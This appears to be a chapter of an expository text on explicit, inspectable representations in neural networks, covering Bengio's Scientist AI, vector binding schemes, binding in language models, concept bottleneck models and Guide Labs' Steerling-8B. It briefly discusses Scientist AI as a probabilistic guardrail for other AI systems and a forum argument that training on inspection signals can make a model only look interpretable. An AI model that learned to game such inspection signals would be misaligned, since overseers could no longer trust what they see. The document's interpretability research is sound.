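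### Statements with probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a larger role for explicit statements in a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without having goals of its own. The design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the system.

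In the ideal version, the system considers every theory and weights it by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose someone asks how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, the risk is 1%. Under a rival theory, which has a probability of 0.1, the risk is 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, or about 7%. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report 1%. If a safety rule blocked any action with a risk above 5%, a system would block this action only if it considered both theories. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail of this kind for other AI systems.

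The design of Scientist AI also separates "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, including their errors and lies. Scientist AI would treat the writing as an observation from which to infer whether X is true, so it could give a widespread falsehood a high probability of appearing in a text but a low probability of being true. This addresses part of Chalmers's demand that researchers record a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself, because a probability is a degree of belief.

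Silver and Mitchell treat a sentence as a description of thinking that happens elsewhere, whereas Scientist AI is intended to make its answers depend causally on the statements. An editor could also add a statement to the data or the assumptions and ask the question again, without finding which weights to change.

However, no computer can add up every possible theory, so a trained network has to approximate the sum, and its approximations may be inconsistent with each other. It might rate "the bridge is old and unsafe" as more probable than "the bridge is unsafe", which violates the rules of probability, or still rate the bridge as safe after learning that its cables have rusted. Lean's kernel can reject an invalid step because validity depends only on form, but there is no comparable program for deciding how probable an everyday statement should be. Engineers can still test for consistency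 by giving the network new evidence and checking whether its answers to related questions all change by the amounts that the rules of probability require.

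## Encoding structured facts in vectors

Sentences use word order or grammar to show who did what to whom. Vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with, have no obvious equivalent. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a common picture of neural representation to explain this difficulty. In this picture, each concept has a vector, and the network adds the vectors of the concepts present. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Because addition ignores order, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, and so do "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

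A network could avoid this by using unrelated vectors for "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object". But 10,000 words in 20 roles would need 200,000 vectors, and nothing the network learned about dogs as subjects would carry over to dogs as objects. A better solution to the binding problem would combine any word with any role by the same method.

### The systematicity dispute

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind partly on the grounds that people who can think one thought, such as "John loves the girl", can also think its reverse. They called this property systematicity. A network can learn to handle both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", but it could equally well learn only one. They concluded that a network explains systematicity only if it implements a symbolic system, in which case the explanation lies in the symbols.

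Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies: that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and that people are less so. Smolensky's tensor product representations, which he published in full in 1990, are the best-known reply of the first kind. He treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as "dog", in roles, such as "agent". Each filler and each role has a vector. Binding multiplies every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r, which produces a matrix, and the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

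T = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Suppose "dog" is (2, −1), "man" is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1). Binding "dog" to the agent role gives a matrix with (2, −1) in the first column and zeros in the second. Binding "man" to the patient role gives a matrix with zeros in the first column and (1, 3) in the second. The sum of the two matrices contains both vectors, and swapping "dog" and "man" swaps its columns. Multiplying the sum by the agent vector returns (2, −1), or "dog". This step, called unbinding, can also be exact for other role vectors, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others.

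Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products do not have parts in the way that symbols do. The written sentence "dog bites man" contains the word "dog", and a program can respond to that word. In most tensor products, each number mixes contributions from several fillers, so the vector for "dog" does not appear anywhere and, Fodor and McLaughlin argued, cannot cause anything. They added that a designer could still build a network that handles "dog bites man" but not "man bites dog", so tensor products do not explain systematicity.

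Their argument about causes relies on too strict a requirement. The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in the same year that a representation can have parts in a useful sense if reliable operations can build it from those parts and recover them from it. Researchers can then test whether a network's behaviour depends on those parts. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, did so with the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edited a network's internal vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

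Fodor and McLaughlin were right that tensor products make systematicity possible without guaranteeing it. Griffiths and colleagues report that even networks trained on perfectly systematic data do not reliably generalise systematically. The lack of a guarantee matters more to theorists of the mind than to engineers, who can build the operations into the system.

### Binding without growing

Tensor products grow quickly. If every vector has 1,000 numbers, one bound pair has a million, and binding that pair to another role produces a billion. Vector symbolic architectures, which researchers have developed since the 1990s, keep every vector the same length but give up exactness. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, use a version by Tony Plate in which binding is circular convolution:

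cⱼ = Σₖ aₖ × b₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎

The index j − k wraps round from the start of the vector to its end. The formula sums the tensor product's matrix along its diagonals, reducing N × N numbers to N. The result resembles neither a nor b. Bundling is ordinary addition, and its result resembles each vector added. Unbinding uses a role's inverse to recover a noisy version of the filler. Clean-up then compares this version with a stored vocabulary and picks the most similar entry.

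Other architectures bind by multiplying two vectors element by element. This is easy to do by hand when every element is +1 or −1, because each vector is then its own inverse. Take these six vectors, with each sign standing for a 1:

| Role or word | Vector |
|---|---|
| AGENT | + + + + − − − − |
| ACTION | + + − − + + − − |
| PATIENT | + − + − + − + − |
| dog | + − + + − + − − |
| bite | + − + − − − + + |
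| man | − − + − + + − + |

To encode "dog bites man", bind each word to its role and add the results:

AGENT × dog = (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1)

ACTION × bite = (1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

PATIENT × man = (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)

Sum = (1, −1, 1, 3, 1, −3, −1, −1)

"Man bites dog" gives (1, −1, 1, −1, −3, −3, −1, −1), so the order now matters. To ask who did the biting, multiply the sum for "dog bites man" by AGENT:

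(1, −1, 1, 3, −1, 3, 1, 1)

This is nearly the vector for "dog", but two of its numbers are too large and the last two have the wrong sign. Clean-up multiplies it element by element with the vector for each word in the vocabulary and adds up the products. "Dog" scores 8, while "bite" and "man" both score 0, so the answer is "dog". Random vectors of this length would often give the wrong word. Joffe and Eliasmith use 4,096 numbers per vector in their experiments.

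### How many facts fit

With random vectors of +1s and −1s, the right word scores about N, the length of the vector. Every other bound pair in the sum adds a random amount with a standard deviation of √N, so k pairs produce noise of about √(k × N). With N = 1,024 and 25 pairs, the right word scores about 1,024 and the noise is 160. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the highest-scoring wrong word typically scores a little over three times the noise, or about 520, so clean-up nearly always works. With 100 pairs, the noise is 320 and the highest-scoring wrong word typically scores about 1,040, so clean-up fails about half the time.

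Besides adding noise, storing several facts in one vector makes it unclear which parts belong to the same fact. If a program adds the vectors for "dog bites man" and "cat chases mouse" and queries the sum for the agent, "dog" and "cat" score equally well. The sum also contains both "bite" and "chase", but it does not record which animal did which. The designer has to bind each fact to its own label or keep the facts in separate vectors.

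Nested statements need similar care. In the version with +1s and −1s, AGENT × AGENT cancels out, so when one sentence is the agent of another, the inner sentence's own agent loses its role. Circular convolution avoids this because binding a vector to itself gives a new vector. Joffe and Eliasmith use this property to number the items in a list, with TWO as ONE bound to ONE. But convolution gives the same result in either order, so it cannot distinguish the agent of the patient from the patient of the agent unless the designer also scrambles the elements in a fixed way.

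Clean-up can return only what is in its vocabulary. If a sentence contains a vector for "wolf" and the vocabulary does not, the program returns the closest stored word. With a minimum score, the program could detect that something was wrong, but not that the missing word was "wolf". People therefore need an ordinary list of symbols, kept outside the vectors, to read them.

### Semantic pointers

Random vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are no more alike than those for "dog" and "invoice". Chris Eliasmith, whose group built the ARC solver described below, instead uses semantic pointers, which are compressed versions of richer representations. In Spaun, a brain model that his group published in 2012, a vision network reduces a picture of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to 50 numbers. The model can bind this short vector into a list as it would any other filler. It can also run the network in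 reverse to turn the vector back into a typical picture of the digit.

A semantic pointer carries a compressed version of the content it refers to, unlike a pointer in programming, which is only an address. A program can therefore compare two semantic pointers without unpacking either. Compression loses detail, but the pointer links the item in the statement directly to what the system perceived, whereas Dual-PECCS needed shared WordNet numbers to connect its two components.

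Vectors can also encode positions on a continuous scale. Binding ONE to itself three times gives the third place in a list, and a generalised formula allows fractions, such as 2.5 times. To encode a point (x, y), a program binds a vector X to itself x times, binds another vector Y to itself y times, and binds the two results together. Binding two points adds their coordinates, so a program can move an object with a single operation. The encoded position can then be a filler in a larger structure, whereas a point in a conceptual space needs extra machinery to be used this way.

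### Solving visual puzzles

Raven's progressive matrices are an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes that change according to hidden rules. Joffe and Eliasmith describe an early solver, by Daniel Rasmussen and Eliasmith, that unbinds each cell from the next to find what changed, averages these changes into one rule vector, and applies it to predict the missing cell. In 2023, Michael Hersche and colleagues published a neuro-vector-symbolic architecture that used a neural network to translate the pictures into structured vectors and vector operations to infer the rules. It scored 87.7% on RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles of this kind, then a record. The puzzles vary only a few attributes by a few kinds of rule, and the designers had supplied the system with both.

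The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) has no such fixed list of rules. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In one task, for example, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver encodes each object's colour, centre and shape as vectors. It uses quick similarity calculations, which they compare to System 1, to guess what counts as an object, which objects correspond and which property changed. A search process, their System 2, looks for the simplest set of actions that explains the examples. Small networks then learn when each action applies by comparing objects with a prototype vector that a person can display and inspect. Both processes work on the same vectors, so the solver does not have to translate between them.

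These are the percentages of tasks it solved completely:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training tasks | 10.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation tasks | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation tasks | 0.0 |
| 1D-ARC (grids with a single row) | 83.1 |
| Sort-of-ARC (move certain objects by one cell) | 94.5 |

The solver does much better on 1D-ARC than GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that averages about 42%, and uses far less computation. On the full corpus, the solver is not competitive. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in December 2024, almost a year before the solver appeared, and later models have scored higher. People score about 85%.

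The low scores are weak evidence about binding itself. The solver can choose from only eleven hand-written actions and six definitions of an object, and it cannot apply several actions in a row to one object. It also generalises poorly, reproducing all the worked examples in 48.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks but answering only 10.8% correctly. This is partly because it confuses similar shapes. On Sort-of-ARC, it scored 100% when the rule concerned colour but 89% when it concerned shape, because it sometimes moved U-shaped objects when the rule was to move O-shaped ones.

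### Do language models bind?

Language models may learn to use something like tensor products, even though nobody designs them to. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted a tensor product equation to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They began with ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, every network still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. An equation that ignored order did badly on these networks but worked well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, because the original order is irrelevant to that task.

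The researchers then studied seven language models. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a model's vector for the full stop, and the decoder still worked when they gave it the equation's output instead. In one model, GPT-OSS, they replaced the vectors for the whole input with the equations' output in tasks involving arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and the model's behaviour was largely unchanged. The equations also handled new combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, even though the word was never a subject in the data used to fit them.

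This is strong evidence that the vectors contain roles and fillers, but the researchers had to propose the roles. An equation can also succeed even if it makes distinctions that the network does not. For complex sentences, word positions fitted the full-stop vectors better than grammatical roles did. Someone reading such a vector might learn that "dog" was the second word, but would still have to work out that the dog did the biting.

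Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the process that uses such roles. They gave Llama3-70B patterns of arbitrary words, such as "lamp river lamp, stone coat stone, glass bird", where the correct next word is "glass". The model was right 95% of the time. Some attention heads in its early layers represent the third word of each example as a repeat of the first or the second, largely regardless of what the word is. Heads in the middle layers predict which of these variables comes next, and later heads look up the word it stands for. Disabling heads in any of these three groups quickly destroyed the model's performance, while disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were disabled. The variables still contained some information about the actual words, which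 Yang and colleagues suggest might explain why an argument's content affects language models' judgments of its logic, as it does people's.

Whether a network develops such variables depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns. They replaced the internal vector for one role with the vector for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed after training on 200 examples, but always did after training on 100,000. If every word had kept the same role throughout training, the swap again had almost no effect, although the networks answered ordinary test questions nearly perfectly. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, these networks also failed when the words exchanged roles. Networks without attention passed the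 swap test as well as transformers did. These results support Fodor and McLaughlin's point that the same network can become systematic or not, depending on what it learns from.

### Finding a fact in a long list

Li and Webb also tested their networks on facts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", followed by "Bob", to which the answer is "tall". The networks added the same identifying vector, or label, to a name and its attribute, a method that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had earlier found in language models. This works in a transformer because each word keeps its own vector, and attention can find the one with the matching label. It would not work in a vector symbolic architecture, because the sum of all four words and their labels would be the same if Alice were tall and Bob friendly.

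In longer texts, models combine several methods to retrieve a fact. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated these methods by copying a model's internal state from one text into another. In the first text, Ann is the second person and loves pie, and the state is copied just after the model reads a question about what Ann loves. In the second text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. If the copied state means "the second person", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

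All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 people in the list, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but in one model it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The positional signal there blurs across neighbouring entries, and the other two mechanisms compensate. A formula combining all three had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

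When each item has several attributes, positions can form a grid. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that say where objects such as a table and a brush were each manufactured and designed. In two models with 8 billion parameters, one direction in the vectors for the countries encodes the order in which the text introduces the objects, and another does the same for the relations. If the brush was designed in France, "France" is in the cell for the second object (the brush) and the second relation (design). Moving a model's internal state one cell along made the neighbouring answer more likely and the original less likely. Disturbing these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little effect.

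Language models also lose track of bindings as the number of bindings grows. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of people and their tasks and measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway to chance. Among eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number was roughly proportional to the parameter count raised to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised it by about three quarters. In a broader test that included models with up to 12 billion parameters but measured the halfway point more coarsely, the median was 3 pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for those trained with newer methods. These figures do not describe leading models, which are much larger. The decline in recall resembles the growing noise in a bundled vector, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not establish its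 cause.

### Rules and networks in one notation

Pedro Domingos proposed a programming language in 2025, called tensor logic, that writes logical rules and neural networks as the same kind of equation. Take the rule that x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z. Let P(x,y) be 1 if x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise. Then:

G(x,z) = step( Σᵧ P(x,y) × P(y,z) )

The step function returns 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A layer of a neural network has the same form, so one program could contain both. Domingos also shows how to replace the tables of 0s and 1s with learned vectors, so that a rule about one object partly applies to similar ones. This makes hybrid systems easier to write, but someone still has to supply the rules or work out what the learned numbers mean.

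### Structured vectors as a declarative layer

Composability is the main strength of structured vectors. Any filler can go in any role, and a whole statement can be a filler in another statement. But the vectors contain no rules of inference, so a program that stores premises as vectors still needs instructions for deriving a conclusion from them. It must also clean up the intermediate results before noise builds up.

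In a designed system, the items are largely *separable*. A program can subtract AGENT × dog from a sum without changing the other pairs. However, the pairs interfere with one another when the program reads them, so adding enough new facts can make an old one unrecoverable. The vectors are *readable* to anyone who has the vocabulary, and *causally used* as long as the program computes its answers from them. The program can *edit* the statement by subtracting AGENT × dog and adding AGENT × wolf.

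Language models meet the requirements less well. Experiments that swap or move internal vectors are good evidence of causal use, at least on short, artificial texts. Reading the vectors is harder, because researchers have to guess the roles, which are often just positions. Editing is also less reliable. If researchers change only the positional signal for a fact, the model may still retrieve the old answer by name. All these experiments concern facts that a model has just read, so even a successful edit is as temporary as a correction typed into its input.

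## Training networks to predict through named concepts

Reading a vector inside an ordinary language model involves guessing what its parts stand for. A designer can avoid the guessing by choosing the names first and training the network to use them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes the standard version of this design. One network, g, turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". A second network, f, predicts the answer y, here the severity of arthritis, from these scores alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)).

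### Correcting a concept

Each training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer. Joint training minimises this sum:

loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term is the error in the answer, the second is the sum of the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two networks independently, so that f learned from the true concepts and received g's predictions only when the system was in use.

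Because f depends only on the scores, a person can correct one of them and get a new prediction. Suppose f predicts severity as 0.3 + 0.5 × spur + 0.6 × narrowing, with both concepts on a scale from 0 to 3. If g gives spur a 2 and narrowing a 1, the predicted severity is 1.9, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist notices that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The prediction drops to 0.9, which rounds to grade 1, without any retraining. Koh and colleagues report that correcting some of the concept mistakes this way improved accuracy substantially.

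With the bottleneck, the jointly trained model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network in one task and less accurate in the other. Using ten concepts for x-rays, it had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Using 112 concepts to tell apart 200 bird species, it misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained version.

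A concept can help a model predict an outcome without causing it. For example, correcting the model's "swelling" score can improve its prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. The correction shows what the model relies on, but not what would happen to a patient whose swelling went down.

### How soft scores leak

A concept may be only present or absent, but its score can be any number between 0 and 1. The score can therefore carry information that the concept's name does not describe, which is called leakage. Suppose "swelling" is not among the concepts, although it would help to predict severity. The network could give a bone spur a score of 0.97 when there is swelling and 0.90 when there is not. A reader would take both scores to mean "spur", but f could learn to predict a higher grade at 0.97.

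Joint training penalizes leakage only slightly. The usual error for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.03 at a score of 0.97 and 0.11 at 0.90. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on concept error, to 0.01 for birds, so lowering a score from 0.97 to 0.90 would add less than 0.001 to the loss. Even a small improvement in the answer would reduce the loss by more than that.

Leakage also interferes with corrections. If the radiologist replaces 0.90 with the true value of 1, f may react as if there were severe swelling. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can therefore make a leaky model less accurate. The paper measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the highest accuracy possible using only the true concepts. For example, if two equally common species had the same 112 attributes, no predictor using only those attributes could tell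 them apart more than half the time. A model with 80% accuracy would have 30 percentage points of leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage between concepts. When concepts leak into each other, the spur score might also contain information about how narrow the joint is. Someone who corrected only the narrowing score would leave the old finding in the spur score, so the two concepts would not really be separable.

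*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. The label-free concept bottleneck, an earlier design, leaked a lot of class information because its final layer could predict the class from continuous concept scores.

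A low leakage score can be misleading, however, because a model can get one without using its concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information their predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true concepts did. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based design scored 0.002, but the energy-based design predicts the answer from the image, not its concepts.

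The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.97, but it also removes information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Independent training also helps, because f is trained only on true concepts and so cannot learn a code. On the bird task, it did four points worse than joint training. Some of joint training's advantage may have come from leakage, though the jointly trained model also identified the concepts slightly better.

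### Reasoning shortcuts

Concept labels are expensive, so many hybrid systems are trained on final answers alone. A network identifies the concepts, and a logical rule derives the answer from them. Concepts other than the intended ones often give the right answers equally well, though designers hope they won't.

Suppose a network has to read images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, but its training labels give only the sums of pairs: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. To get the first two sums right, the network must read 0 and 3 correctly, but it can get the third right even if it swaps 1 and 2. It would then make no mistakes in training, but given images of 1 and 3, it would read the 1 as a 2 and answer 5 instead of 4. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system satisfies its rules using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts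 in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a similar swap of 1 and 2 as its first example.

Unlike leakage, a shortcut can occur even when every concept is a hard yes or no. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that shortcuts are optimal solutions to the usual training objective, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports. More computation or a better optimiser therefore may not remove them. In the example, adding the label 1 + 3 = 4 would remove the shortcut, because only the correct reading satisfies it.

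A shortcut exists when someone could relabel the concepts without changing any answer in the training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis* proves that ruling out every swap of two concepts is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding shortcuts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a network that learns only from who wins can't swap rock and paper, because paper would then beat scissors. But it can read rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock and still get every result right, so no amount of data about winners would reveal the mistake.

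When the data cannot identify the concepts, a system should at least be uncertain about them. In the digit example, it should give a probability of one half to "1 and 2" and one half to "2 and 1". Many systems cannot represent this because they assign probabilities to each image independently. If each image is equally likely to be a 1 or a 2, the system also gives a probability of one quarter each to "1 and 1" and "2 and 2", neither of which sums to 3. Training penalises this, so the system settles on one reading without evidence for it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists several remedies, such as training a varied group of models or using one model that can represent probabilities for whole combinations. These methods reveal the ambiguity, which someone still has to resolve.

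### Grounding concepts in one example

Showing the network an example of each concept can resolve the ambiguity. Galván-López and colleagues built Soft-PNet, which needs one labelled image per concept. It makes altered copies of the image, converts them all into vectors, and averages the vectors to get the concept's prototype. The closer a new image's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability Soft-PNet assigns to that concept, much as in a conceptual space.

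The rules then narrow the possibilities. Suppose the digits in two images sum to 10, and the prototypes give the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8. They give the second a 50% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 2. The pair (3, 7) scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while (8, 2) scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If these are the only candidates with the right sum, and the system weights them in proportion to their scores, it trains the network towards a mixture of 83% (3, 7) and 17% (8, 2).

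The researchers compared Soft-PNet with a method that searches the permitted combinations without prototypes, and with an earlier prototype method by Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

| Task | Method | Digits | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | No prototypes | 27% | 5% |
| Adding two digits | Earlier prototype method | 85% | 74% |
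| Adding two digits | Soft-PNet | 96% | 93% |
| Checking 4 × 4 sudoku boards | No prototypes | 32% | 76% |
| Checking 4 × 4 sudoku boards | Earlier prototype method | 99% | 91% |
| Checking 4 × 4 sudoku boards | Soft-PNet | 99% | 90% |

The sudoku result without prototypes is the most worrying, because someone who looked only at the final answers would think the system mostly worked. The labels mark whether a board is valid, and a valid board stays valid if its 1s and 2s are swapped. Four digits can be renamed in 24 ways, and the labels cannot distinguish between them. In the addition task, wrong concepts led to wrong sums because the test pairs combined odd and even digits, which the training pairs never did.

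Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that prototypes avoid shortcuts if they are separated well enough. Soft-PNet's main advantage over their method is that designers do not have to write a new loss function for each task. But it needs a representative collection of permitted combinations, which may be hard to produce for complicated rules. One labelled image would also work much less well for a concept such as "overdue invoice" than it does for a handwritten 3.

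### Concept layers in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to existing language models. To classify text, they asked ChatGPT for concepts associated with each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. They scored each text on each concept by comparing their vectors, then trained the concept layer to match these scores. A weighted sum of the layer's outputs determined the predicted class.

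On four text datasets, accuracy was within a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two. But the researchers had used the true class labels to "correct" the training scores, setting a text's score to zero for every concept that belonged to a different class. If a positive review complained about the price, its target for "overpriced" was 0. This step raised accuracy by one to five points, but it also trained the concept scores to reflect information about the class that the concepts' names do not mention.

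An experiment on restaurant reviews shows both the strength of the design and this weakness. One customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified the review as negative. When the researchers removed the concept "overpriced", "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the prediction became positive. Across the test set, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of them did express the removed concept. The rest may be that model's mistakes, or the concept may have partly detected negative reviews in general.

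Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts could determine every next word. The researchers placed a second layer without named concepts beside the concept layer, and the output depended on both. To keep the second layer from encoding the named concepts too, they trained a classifier to detect those concepts in it and trained the layer to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance, a method they call adversarial training.

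They then set one concept high and the others to zero, and checked whether the generated text matched. The concepts here were the classes of each collection, such as "sport" and "business" for news:

| Texts | Concepts detected, with adversarial training | Concepts detected, without | Successful steering, with | Successful steering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
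| Business reviews (Yelp) | 99% | 98% | 95% | 69% |
| News | 94% | 94% | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99% | 99% | 76% | 21% |

Without adversarial training, the concepts matched their labels just as well but had much less influence on the text. A high detection score therefore does not show that a model uses its concepts.

### Steerling-8B

The start-up Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a concept layer from the start of training. It released the model's weights in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. The results are the company's own.

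The company first used a language model to tag 44 million short passages and a program to group the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". Another model then labelled the training text with these concepts. The labels record which concepts occur in a passage, but not which words express them. In a small study, people preferred the generated names to names other people had written for the same concepts, but judged that the typical words for a concept formed a recognisable idea only 55% of the time.

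Steerling's concept module comes just before the output layer. It splits the model's internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers in training and that have no names in advance. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, every word's score is also a sum of three contributions. For example, "portfolio" might get 1.5 points from named concepts, 3.5 from discovered ones and 1.0 from the residual, for a total of 6.0.

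This breakdown is always exact, even if the concepts describe the model poorly. If the named concepts contributed only 0.5, the residual would be 2.0 and the total would still be 6.0. With the residual included, the output layer receives all of h, so the module is not a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense. Training discourages the model from relying on the residual by penalising poor reconstruction and sometimes dropping the residual at random.

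The earlier *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describes the module without a residual, so every prediction has to go through concepts. According to the technical report, the company kept a residual because removing it in trials with a smaller model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The announcement of the weights, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model has little effect on several tasks. Both results could be true if the residual mainly helps the model to learn.

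By the company's measure, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the output after the final stage of training. This figure includes the discovered concepts, so the share from named concepts is smaller, possibly much smaller.

### What the concepts cost in capability

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six other models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks. The others averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling's score is respectable for the computation it used, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts lower the score.

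In a fairer test, the company trained small models with and without the concept module and found that both improved at similar rates as computation increased. It concludes that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. However, these experiments stopped at about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²², and the company reports no ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The design therefore scaled fairly predictably, but this doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the module.

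### Labels, causes and steering

A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model's activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it.

The earlier steering experiments by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues and Steerling's first training run both support the general objection. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state at several layers. After the first run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module when steered this way, however strong the intervention. The company traced this to the fact that training had included no such interventions.

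It then trained the model on them. One new loss rewarded the module for registering an added concept, and another rewarded the model for producing words typical of that concept. A language model judged the generated texts from 0 to 2 on how clearly they expressed the concept and how well they read. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
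|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after first run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after first run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after first run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

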